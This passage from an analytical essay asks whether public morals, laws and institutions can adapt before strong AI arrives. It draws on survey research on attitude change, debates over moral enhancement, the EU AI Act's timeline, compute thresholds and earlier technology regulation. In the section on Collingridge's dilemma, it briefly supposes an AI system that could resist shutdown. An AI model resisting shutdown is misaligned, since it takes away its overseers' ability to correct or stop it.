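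The effect on institutions is easy to calculate. Suppose technology moves *s* times as fast as before, and an institution works *r* times as fast. A decision that used to take *T* years now takes *T*/*r* years, and in that time technology changes as much as it once did in

(*s*/*r*) × *T* years.

If technology moves ten times as fast and legislatures don't speed up, technology will change as much in the three years it takes to pass a law as it used to in thirty. It would be as if legislators had started writing an internet law in 1995 and passed it in 2025. If AI helped them work twice as fast, there would still be fifteen years' worth of change before the law passed. They would have to work ten times as fast to be no worse off than before, which is hard for a body that has to hold elections and public hearings.

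Tenfold acceleration remains hypothetical. METR's figure of 1.9 applies to well-defined tasks at one company, and at that pace a three-year law on AI would coincide with nearly six years' worth of such progress. Even so, some people who follow AI for a living already feel short of time. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) recounts that Steve Newman, who helps run an annual AI conference called The Curve, opened the October 2026 meeting by saying that no single person could make sense of developments any longer.

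### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology like electricity or the internet, think institutions will have much more time than this. A discovery in a laboratory changes little until companies turn it into products and people learn to use them. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. If AI spreads the same way, legislators and regulators can learn from its early uses before most of the economy depends on it.

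Narayanan (July 2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement that drives an intelligence explosion. He added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work. Like the forecasts, his view therefore depends partly on whether runaway progress occurs, which Erdil thinks is unlikely and Kokotajlo thinks is probable.

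Slow adoption across the economy would not prevent that event, because it needs only a few early adopters, and AI companies adopt their own tools quickly. In October, OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, though running time is a poor measure of quality. Criminals and would-be dictators also don't have to wait for the average hospital or ministry to start using AI. Slow adoption might even help them if defenders were slower than attackers to use the new tools.

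Superintelligence might also spread faster than electricity did, since it could do much of the work of adoption itself. The philosopher Dan Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this possibility. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he separates where AI is heading from how fast and how large the change will be. Someone could agree with Patel that AI will eventually do most AI research, and with Narayanan that the rest of society will take decades to adjust.

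The evidence on adoption in 2026 is mixed. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, near-daily use of AI more than doubled, and the price of a given level of performance was falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

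Daily life had changed much less. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert took a few weeks off for his wedding that summer and found that it would have been easy not to think about AI at all. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that AI was still "a rounding error in everyday life" because most people had gained no very tangible new goods from it. A November talk in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, similarly described people as adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

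Both descriptions can be true, because revenue can grow quickly when a few companies spend heavily, even if most people use AI for little more than searching and making pictures. So far, the record supports Narayanan and Kapoor more strongly on the wider economy than on the companies that build AI. A health ministry may well have years to write rules for AI in hospitals, but if Lifland and colleagues are right, the people responsible for aligning an automated AI researcher may have only months.

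## How fast moral attitudes change

The forecasts of late 2026 put strong AI between about one and fourteen years away. The third premise is that people's morals and institutions cannot change enough in that time. Sociologists have good evidence on the part about morals, because several countries run surveys in which the same people answer the same questions years apart.

Large moral changes can happen within a lifetime. In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. These totals don't show whether adults changed their minds or whether supporters of the law died while young people who opposed it grew up. Replacing one generation with another takes decades, so the speed of moral change depends largely on how often adults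 change their minds.

### Two models of attitude change

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote the two possibilities as equations. Suppose a survey regularly asks a woman whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work. Let *y*ₜ be her answer at time *t*, on a numerical scale, and let *v*ₜ be whatever moves her at that time, such as a new colleague or a story in the news. In the active updating model,

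*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ.

Her answer is her previous answer plus a change. The change lasts, because her next answer will start from this one. In the settled dispositions model,

*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ.

Here *U* is a fixed personal baseline that she acquired before the survey began, mostly when she was young. The news story may still change her answer, but the effect wears off by the next survey.

If she answers 4 the first time and 6 the second time, the models predict different third answers. Active updating predicts 6, her latest view. Settled dispositions predicts 5, because the average of two noisy answers is the best available guess at her baseline. Kiley and Vaisey combined both predictions in one equation:

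expected *y*₃ = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁.

In this equation α is a constant, and β measures how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones. The important quantity is φ, the weight on the more recent answer. It equals 0.5 if everybody's views are settled and rises toward 1 if people update them. With φ at 0.6, α at zero and β at 1, the woman's expected third answer would be 5.2.

### What repeated surveys show

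Kiley and Vaisey estimated φ for 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, using data from Americans who took the General Social Survey three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. Most of the estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6. They found no evidence of updating on 75 questions, about 40 percent, many of which concerned abortion, civil liberties, race and gender.

One survey question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first survey and the second, and 147 of those gave the new answer again in the third. If all 257 had merely been wavering, about half of them, or 129, would have repeated the new answer. If *x* people truly changed their minds and half of the rest repeated their new answer by chance, then *x* + (257 − *x*)/2 = 147, so *x*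 is 37, which is less than 2 percent of the sample.

By Kiley and Vaisey's count, fewer than 1 percent of people made a lasting change over two years on most questions, and no more than 5 percent did on any question. Confidence in banks and in the leaders of the executive branch was among the attitudes that changed most, but the banks and leaders had changed too, since the country had been through a financial crisis and elected a new president. Lasting change was also more common in behaviour that other people reinforce. Someone who starts going to church, for example, makes friends there who give them a reason to go back. Age also mattered on some questions. People under 30, unlike older people, were still revising whether they thought of themselves as liberal or conservative.

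If all adults moved the same distance in the same direction, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would not reflect it. Mistakes in answering or recording also pull φ toward 0.5, because they look like wavering.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) compared the models again by fitting each one to all three of a person's answers, instead of only predicting the last. It analysed the survey's three panels (groups of repeat respondents) separately, so the same 183 questions gave 536 datasets. The settled model fitted better in 71 percent of these and the updating model in 16 percent, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, none of them about moral attitudes: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home, or went to bars.

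The second study also partly checks for common shifts in attitudes, which the first could not detect. Vaisey and Kiley tested a model in which neither the personal baselines nor the average answer changed over four years, and it fitted 83 percent of the data sets acceptably. A large common shift would have moved the average. But four years is short, and they acknowledge that settled attitudes can still change when circumstances do.

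More change appears in longer records. Lersch (*Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, 2023) used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, though these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, 2023) argued that the two sides seemed further apart than they were because researchers had asked whether people change, not how much. They examined 609 items from seven surveys and concluded that change within a person is common but usually small. In the United States, it was less common among college graduates, the group from which AI companies and governments mostly recruit.

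Outside the United States, generations also account for much of the change. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, studied 56 questions that the World Values Survey asked between 1981 and 2020 in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. This survey interviews different people each time, so it cannot follow individuals, but it can follow a cohort, meaning people born in the same period. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey first predicted answers from birth cohort alone. They then let each cohort's average opinion rise or fall steadily over time, and compared how much of the variation in answers each version explained:

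τ = variation explained by cohort alone ÷ variation explained when cohorts can also change.

When τ is close to 1, differences between generations account for nearly all of the change in an attitude, and when it is close to 0, people of all ages have changed together. τ does not measure how fast attitudes change, but most of them barely changed in four decades.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also asked 802 people in the eight countries how hard others in their country would find it to discuss each question. The harder a subject was to discuss, the more the change in attitudes tended to come from new generations, though the effect was small. People may hold their views on these subjects too deeply to revise them, or may seldom hear what others think. Moral questions, such as abortion and euthanasia, were among the hardest to discuss.

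### The exception

Across these countries, attitudes to homosexuality changed more consistently than any other attitudes. In the American panels, answers to all six questions about gay rights showed active updating. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to intense public attention and to a shift among political leaders. Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed gay marriage during those years, and some Republicans followed. American opinion on legalising marijuana also changed a lot, but mostly because younger people replaced older ones.

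Differences between generations mattered even for attitudes toward homosexuality. In the United States, birth cohort alone explained about two thirds of what the fuller model explained (τ ≈ 0.67). In Sweden, people changing their minds and differences between generations contributed about equally to the change.

Expecting the same speed on other issues would be risky. Kiley and Vaisey point out that public attention is scarce, so only a few subjects can get this much at once. AI now gets plenty of attention, including from politicians, but attention can harden opinions as well as change them. The panels are also too old to show whether conversations with chatbots change adults' minds more lastingly than newspapers did.

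*World Value Drift*, a blog post about a study of 76 countries, reports that national values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, most of all on whether homosexuality is justifiable. If several countries can build strong AI, moral progress in some of them may not protect the others.

### The arithmetic of generations

A simple example shows how long it takes for generations to change a norm. Suppose that 30 percent of the adults who die each year support the norm, that 70 percent of the young people who reach adulthood support it, and that 1.75 percent of the adult population turns over each year. If nobody changes their mind, support rises each year by

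0.0175 × (70 − 30) = 0.7 percentage points.

A rise of 20 points, enough to turn a 40 percent minority into a 60 percent majority, would take about 29 years. It takes less time if adults change their minds as well:

| Net lasting gain among existing adults, per year | Total rise per year | Time for a 20-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 points | 29 years |
| 0.5 points | 1.2 points | 17 years |
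| 2.5 points | 3.2 points | 6 years |

The middle row corresponds to 1 percent of people making a lasting change over two years, and the bottom row to 5 percent, the most that Kiley and Vaisey found on any question. Their way of counting misses about half of the real converts, but in both rows everyone who changes moves toward the norm, whereas real converts move in both directions and their changes partly cancel out.

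If strong AI arrives in 2040, only the bottom row leaves enough time for a 20-point shift. If it arrives in a year or two, no row does. The example also assumes that most young people already support the norm. Most young people would first have to adopt a concern that is new to nearly everybody, such as concern for digital minds.

### Abolition and committed minorities

Abolishing slavery took much longer. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a written protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers, who set it aside. The Quakers of Philadelphia did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776. In 1787 twelve men founded a committee in London to end the British slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war, and Brazil in 1888, two hundred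 years after the Germantown protest. Progress also reversed at times. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848.

Two centuries would be far too slow for AI, but the London committee got the slave trade banned in only twenty years, without first having to convert everybody. Parliament outvoted the slave owners, most of whom it never persuaded that they were wrong, and then paid them £20 million in compensation. Historians still dispute how much moral conviction contributed, since slave revolts and changing economic interests also put pressure on Parliament.

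A 2018 experiment by the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues suggests how a small, determined group might change a norm. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, pairs of players saw a picture of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. Every group soon agreed on one name. The researchers then added people instructed to stick to a different name. Most of the other players switched to the new name if these newcomers made up about a quarter of the group or more, but the old name survived if they made up less.

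The experiment shows that a majority is not always necessary, but the 25 percent figure probably does not apply to slavery. The players had little reason to care what they called a stranger's face, and they lost money whenever they failed to match, whereas slave owners stood to lose fortunes by giving up slavery. The result may apply better to habits that people keep mainly because their colleagues do, such as whether AI researchers publish their safety tests. A determined minority could just as well persuade a careful profession to become careless.

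### Whether human nature is the limit

Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that human moral psychology is a deeper obstacle than slow-changing opinion. For nearly all of history, people lived in groups small enough for everybody to know each other, and their tools could affect only their immediate surroundings. In their view, our moral psychology suits those conditions and not a world in which millions of people may acquire the means to destroy life on Earth. They list biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI and cyberterrorism among these means.

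Persson and Savulescu think the danger is worse because it is easier to harm than to help. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have a chance to save as many. Life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end it. The British philosopher John Harris finds the claim absurd. His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who tackled a man trying to blow up an airliner in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu answer that a rescuer has to wait for a threat, while a killer can choose when to act. They add that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign in every country, but releasing the virus in the world's major airports could start an epidemic much faster. They seem to be right on this point, at least about weapons of mass destruction.

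In *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement* (2017), Persson and Savulescu describe traits they consider hard-wired, meaning that the traits have a genetic basis and appear under normal social conditions. People care most about family and friends. One sufferer in front of them can move them as much as a crowd. They care less about the distant future than about next week, and they feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. Persson and Savulescu use these traits to explain why rich countries have done so little about climate change and global poverty. The same traits would weaken concern about strong AI, because its possible victims are unidentified people in the future.

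Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, brain stimulation or genetic modification to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They would use it alongside education and law.

Two other philosophers, Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, think this underrates what culture has already achieved, such as human rights and laws against cruelty to animals. In a 2016 chapter that Persson and Savulescu quote at length, they compare narrow moral concern to the armour that certain water fleas grow only if they detect traces of a predator in the water. They argue that people turn against outsiders when they sense danger from disease, scarcity or violence, and care about more people when they feel safe. If they are right, making people safer would do more to widen their sympathies than altering their brains.

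Persson and Savulescu reply that favouritism toward relatives thrives in palaces, where nobody is short of food, and that people neglect even their own future selves, who threaten no one. They also regard many of the laws that Powell and Buchanan admire as a façade. Under the European Union's treaty, member states must "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals", yet farmers there breed and kill billions of them. And a democracy can get better institutions only if voters elect politicians who propose them.

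Powell and Buchanan argue persuasively that human nature does not prevent moral change, since abolition and gay rights both came about without any change in human biology. But their theory is not very reassuring about AI. If people's sympathies narrow when they feel threatened, a race between rival states to build strong AI could make people less responsible at a time when they need to become more so.

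### Freedom and consent

Harris objects that moral enhancement could take away the freedom to do wrong, and virtue along with it, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must." He also doubts that a drug could be precise enough, since one that reduced aggression might dull the anger people ought to feel toward a torturer. He prefers education, public disapproval and law, which he credits with greatly reducing racism over the past century.

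Persson and Savulescu respond that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as a good person does now. Someone too kind to torture a prisoner is no less free than someone who would do it. This is a fair answer if people choose the treatment for themselves, but less so if a government chooses it for them.

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow concentrates on Persson and Savulescu's imagined "God machine", a computer that would step in only when somebody was about to decide on a seriously immoral act. Sparrow compares its subjects to slaves with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slaves are not free, because the master could do so at any moment. Sparrow also expects governments would find it easier to make people docile than to make them good.

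Sparrow then raises what he calls a bootstrapping problem. If people are not responsible enough to handle the technologies they already have, we have little reason to trust them with a technology for altering minds. They would first need strong democratic institutions and citizens who respect each other's rights, and a society that had these might not need the treatment. Andersson makes a similar point in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* about the programme's designers, whose own moral failings would affect it.

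This objection is strong but not quite decisive. One reader replied to Andersson that people can be fallible without being bad. The reader argued that people make good moral decisions most of the time and could use their better judgement to guard against their occasional disastrous failures, much as legislators who sometimes speed can still pass sensible traffic laws.

The treatment might not reach those who need it most. A kind person might take it, but somebody planning a massacre would not, and Russell's physiologists faced the same problem. Another reader of Andersson's article suggested that employers could solve part of it. If hospitals, schools and police forces preferred enhanced applicants, people would take the treatment to get a job, even if they thought they were already good enough. A third reader answered that employers may want loyalty more than goodness. At an AI company,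 a loyal employee might keep quiet about a danger that a good one would report. Hiring policies also wouldn't influence a terrorist who didn't want one of these jobs.

The remaining option is compulsion. In an earlier paper, which Harris quotes, Persson and Savulescu argued that safe and effective moral enhancement should be obligatory. Compulsion would deal with reluctant citizens, but it would also give the government the power that Sparrow fears, and it would not help if the government itself were the danger.

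### Whether enhancement could arrive in time

Even advocates of moral enhancement do not expect it soon. Persson and Savulescu are not confident that safe and effective methods "will be found in the foreseeable future", even with enough money for research. They hope future treatments will strengthen people's concern for others, but they know of no upcoming treatment that would make it less partial. They think oxytocin, a hormone that has raised trust in some experiments, would not make people care more equally about strangers. The review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* also describes universal improvement as unlikely and predicts that stimulation will affect only some moral decisions.

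Research into moral enhancement could also backfire. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, quote a dilemma from the philosopher Elizabeth Fenton. The science that might produce moral enhancement also adds to the knowledge that a malicious minority could use to destroy everyone, but there is no hope of enhancement without it. Carter and Gordon think the dilemma is less severe than it looks, because making people wiser improves both their thinking and their morals. Persson and Savulescu would continue the research, since nobody can undo humanity's existing destructive power.

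Moral enhancement through drugs or genetic modification is very unlikely to change most people before strong AI arrives, even if that happens as late as 2040. A new medicine usually takes a decade or more to go from the laboratory to patients, and researchers have not yet found a promising candidate. Genetic modification would be slower still, because a child born with altered genes in 2027 would not reach adulthood until 2045. AI might speed up the research, but the treatment would then probably come no sooner than the danger from strong AI.

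### Whose morals matter

The moral half of the third premise is well supported for the general public, since most moral attitudes change too slowly to be very different by 2040, let alone 2028. But the premise concerns change "on the scale required", and the public may not be the group that has to change. Probably a few thousand people decide how to build, test and release the most capable AI, and what rules to impose on it. They include frontier developers' senior staff and investors, and officials and legislators in a handful of countries.

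A small group's attitudes can change much faster than a population's, because its members are replaced faster. Suppose a company replaces 20 percent of its researchers each year. If 30 percent of those who leave and 70 percent of those who join support a norm of caution, support rises by 8 percentage points a year. A shift of 20 points would take two and a half years instead of 29, even if nobody changed their mind. Support can fall just as fast if the cautious researchers are the ones who resign.

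This helps much less if technology lets almost anybody cause a catastrophe, as Bostrom fears. Public morality also limits what the few can do, since politicians need votes and companies need customers. But if strong AI is only a few years away, the decisions of these few thousand people are likely to matter more than any change in everyone else's morals.

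## How fast laws and institutions respond to dangerous technology

Slow moral progress would matter much less if laws and institutions could adapt quickly. The other half of the third premise is that they cannot, but history only partly supports this. Binding rules on genetic engineering came less than three years after the first public warning, while binding limits on greenhouse gases took 39 years.

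### Why laws come late

Part of the delay is the pacing problem, which is that law changes more slowly than technology. Even legislators who knew exactly what to do would have to draft a bill, win votes for it and hire people to enforce it, while the technology kept changing.

The rest of the delay comes from ignorance. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. People can steer a technology most easily while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire, and nobody had much reason to object. In 1974 two chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields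 life from ultraviolet light. By then refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all over the world contained them.

Faster legislatures would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because they might pass the wrong law sooner. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. This is sensible for AI in schools, but less useful for deciding whether to release a system that could resist a shutdown.

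In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) divides the delay in governing embodied AI (AI that controls machines such as warehouse robots) into three stages. Observational lag is the time before authorities can reliably see what the technology is doing. Institutional lag is the time they then take to respond, and distributive lag is the time before help reaches the people who lose out. The stages often come in that order, but they can overlap.

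Suppose robots take over carrying goods around a warehouse while the workers keep picking and packing. Employment statistics won't change, because everybody still has a job, even if hours and wages are falling. Officials who notice may find that labour law covers whole jobs, not the tasks within them. Income support may come even later, since welfare systems mostly help people only once they are out of work.

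Liu considers the lag over only when the authorities change an enforceable duty, open a formal review, start a funded programme or deliver material support. Statements and preliminary consultations do not count, so neither would the voluntary declarations on AI that governments signed in 2026. To shorten the lag, Liu suggests agreeing on triggers beforehand. In one example with made-up numbers, a review begins if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 percent. Companies might manipulate the figures they report, but the idea could also work for frontier AI developers. A government could debate and decide now what it will do once AI leads most of a company's AI research.

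Liu's paper offers a way to measure delay but does not measure it, because general-purpose robots are still mostly in laboratories and pilot projects. The European Union's AI Act, a broad and binding law on AI, has a record long enough for delay to be measured.

### The EU AI Act, step by step

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on April 21, 2021. The best-known language model was then OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write a fluent page but often lost coherence. The draft classified AI by its use, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, but it had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the proposal, and negotiators had to add such rules to a bill that was already well advanced. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, which the Commission welcomed on December 9, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial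 intelligence*.

| Step | Date | Months since proposal | Leading OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 | GPT-3 |
| Negotiators agree on it | December 2023 | 32 | GPT-4 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 | GPT-4o |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 45 | o1 |
| Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 | GPT-5 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
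| Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 | |
| Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 | |

The last two dates moved after the Commission changed its mind. In July 2025 it rejected companies' requests for a delay, as Digital Watch's *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice* reports, but four months later it proposed one. The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the lateness of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to supervise companies, which made the rules harder to follow than legislators had expected. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about contact points that were due the previous August, Gao reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*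 (2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The law postponing part of the EU's AI Act took a little over eight months, from November 19, 2025, to July 27, 2026, according to the dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original act took 39 months. The amendment took effect six days before the first duties for high-risk AI would have started. Those duties cover AI in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

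The EU can also add protections quickly. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed it. The harm was easy to see, and few people wanted to defend these systems.

The postponement also did not change the duties of frontier developers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).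 An open letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complains that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

Companies and regulators needed some of this time to learn what the duties meant in practice. But if the EU proposed a new law in January 2027 and again took 63 months to start enforcing it, enforcement would not begin until April 2032. That would leave about eight years to spare on Erdil's forecast, but on the forecast of Lifland and colleagues it would come several years after AI had overtaken human experts.

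### Why compute thresholds age

Even a law passed in time can go out of date. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Legislators chose computing power because they could measure it before anyone knew what the model could do.

The link between training compute and ability is getting weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One is to let the model use more compute while it works on an answer, which has produced especially large gains in mathematics, programming and science. Limits on training compute don't cover these techniques. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate the compute used to run models, compared existing thresholds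 and found that none imposes a duty based on that compute. Developers can also adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Training itself is also becoming more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a model of some fixed ability takes *C* operations today and the yearly factor is *g*, then after *t* years it takes

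*C* / *g*ᵗ.

A dangerous model might take ten times the legal compute threshold to train. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year (*g* = 3), developers could train an equally dangerous model below the threshold after about two years. If *g* is 60, they could do so after about seven months. Regulators can keep lowering the threshold, but it then covers more and more small developers. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train such a model, this kind of regulation would fail altogether.

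The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new Act, and it can name individual models below the threshold as systemic risks. *Beyond Training* discusses defenders of thresholds who accept that regulators also need to test what models can do and monitor them after release. Compute is useful for deciding which models to examine first. But the range from 3 to 60 is too wide to predict how often the threshold will need to change.

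### Four earlier dangers

Four older technologies give a longer record. For each, the table measures the time from a prominent warning to the first important binding rule.

| Danger | Warning | First binding rule in force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Franck Report, June 1945 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, October 1963 | 18 years |
| CFCs | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, January 1989 | 14½ years |
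| Recombinant DNA | Open letter in *Science*, September 1973 | US research guidelines, June 1976 | Under 3 years |
| Climate change | Report to President Johnson, November 1965 | Kyoto Protocol, February 2005 | 39 years |

The length of the gap between warning and first binding rule depends on which dates are chosen, as critics of Ogburn would have expected. For climate change, the gap shrinks to about 26 years if the American National Academy of Sciences' 1979 report on carbon dioxide is counted as the warning. The first binding rule is also rarely enough to remove the danger.

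The response to recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, is the encouraging case. Some biologists feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments, and they did. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines with similar precautions in 1976.

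Recombinant DNA research was easy to restrict after the 1975 Asilomar conference because relatively few laboratories could do it, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody was yet making money from it. The National Institutes of Health could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withhold grants, so it did not have to wait for Congress. But the guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, and Congress never passed the wider law it considered. Today's frontier AI developers are more like those companies than the grant-funded laboratories. The biologists' worst fears also proved exaggerated, and the agency relaxed the rules within a few years, so Asilomar does not show whether scientists would keep up a burdensome restriction for decades.

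Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this for years, but the United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits as it worked on substitutes. Skin cancer worried voters in rich countries, and American officials calculated that the treaty would benefit the United States far more than it cost. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The first version only halved CFC production, but governments tightened it repeatedly as evidence and substitutes improved, much as Collingridge would have advised.

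Nuclear weapons were harder to control because they gave states an advantage over their rivals. The Franck Report, by scientists on the American bomb project, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. The Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, produced a blast of 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. As Nielsen recounts, the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Public pressure for a test ban grew, but the treaty took another nine years. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and France and China did not join.

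Even so, nuclear diplomacy achieved more than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Nielsen gives much of the credit for the nuclear treaties to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. Their founders included the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had resigned from the Manhattan Project on learning that Germany was no longer building a bomb. The scarcity of bomb materials also helped, since making them takes a large, conspicuous industry. But New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

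The response to climate change has been the slowest. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, substitutes were expensive for decades, and most of the harm would fall on people in other countries or on later generations. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target.

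Only a few companies can build the most capable AI models, and they depend on a few makers of advanced chips, so the industry is concentrated, as the CFC industry was. But AI has no substitute that offers the same profits, and states want it for military reasons, as they wanted nuclear weapons. Experts also disagree about the danger of AI far more than they did about ozone by 1987. A success within three years, like the one with recombinant DNA, therefore looks unlikely for a strict worldwide rule but quite possible for narrower rules in one country.

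The first EU duties on frontier AI developers came about eleven years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a faster response than for CFCs. But those duties apply only to companies that offer their models in Europe, and in most places risk management is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions that had begun to turn such practices into law.

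### Civilisational competence

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested a way to judge whether humanity would cope. His MIRI essay, *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*, begins pessimistically. At a meeting about big ideas for improving the world, someone had proposed that countries copy each other's best practices, such as making people organ donors unless they opt out. Everyone agreed that this was obviously right and would never happen. Muehlhauser concluded that a civilisation like this should not be playing with self-improving AI any more than a two-year-old should drive a backhoe. He borrowed a phrase from the climate-policy scholar David Victor, who had said that the necessary actions were "so heroic that we're not going to see them on this planet".

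Muehlhauser did not claim to have proved this. He proposed that researchers first ask how difficult the problem of controlling AI is, and in what ways, and then ask whether civilisation is likely to be competent enough to solve that kind of problem when the time comes. Difficulty and competence both have several dimensions, since a problem can be technically hard but politically easy, and a society can be good at engineering but bad at treaties.

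He thought strong AI looked hard to control for several reasons. Nobody has experience of controlling something much more intelligent than people, which he compared to chimpanzees trying to make humans do what they want. Like Tegmark after him, he expected people to have few chances to learn from their mistakes. Rivals would also have reason to hurry. His pessimism about society's competence didn't rest on a single argument. He combined many observations about what societies manage and what they fail at, as someone might when guessing whether self-driving taxis or a Mars colony will come first.

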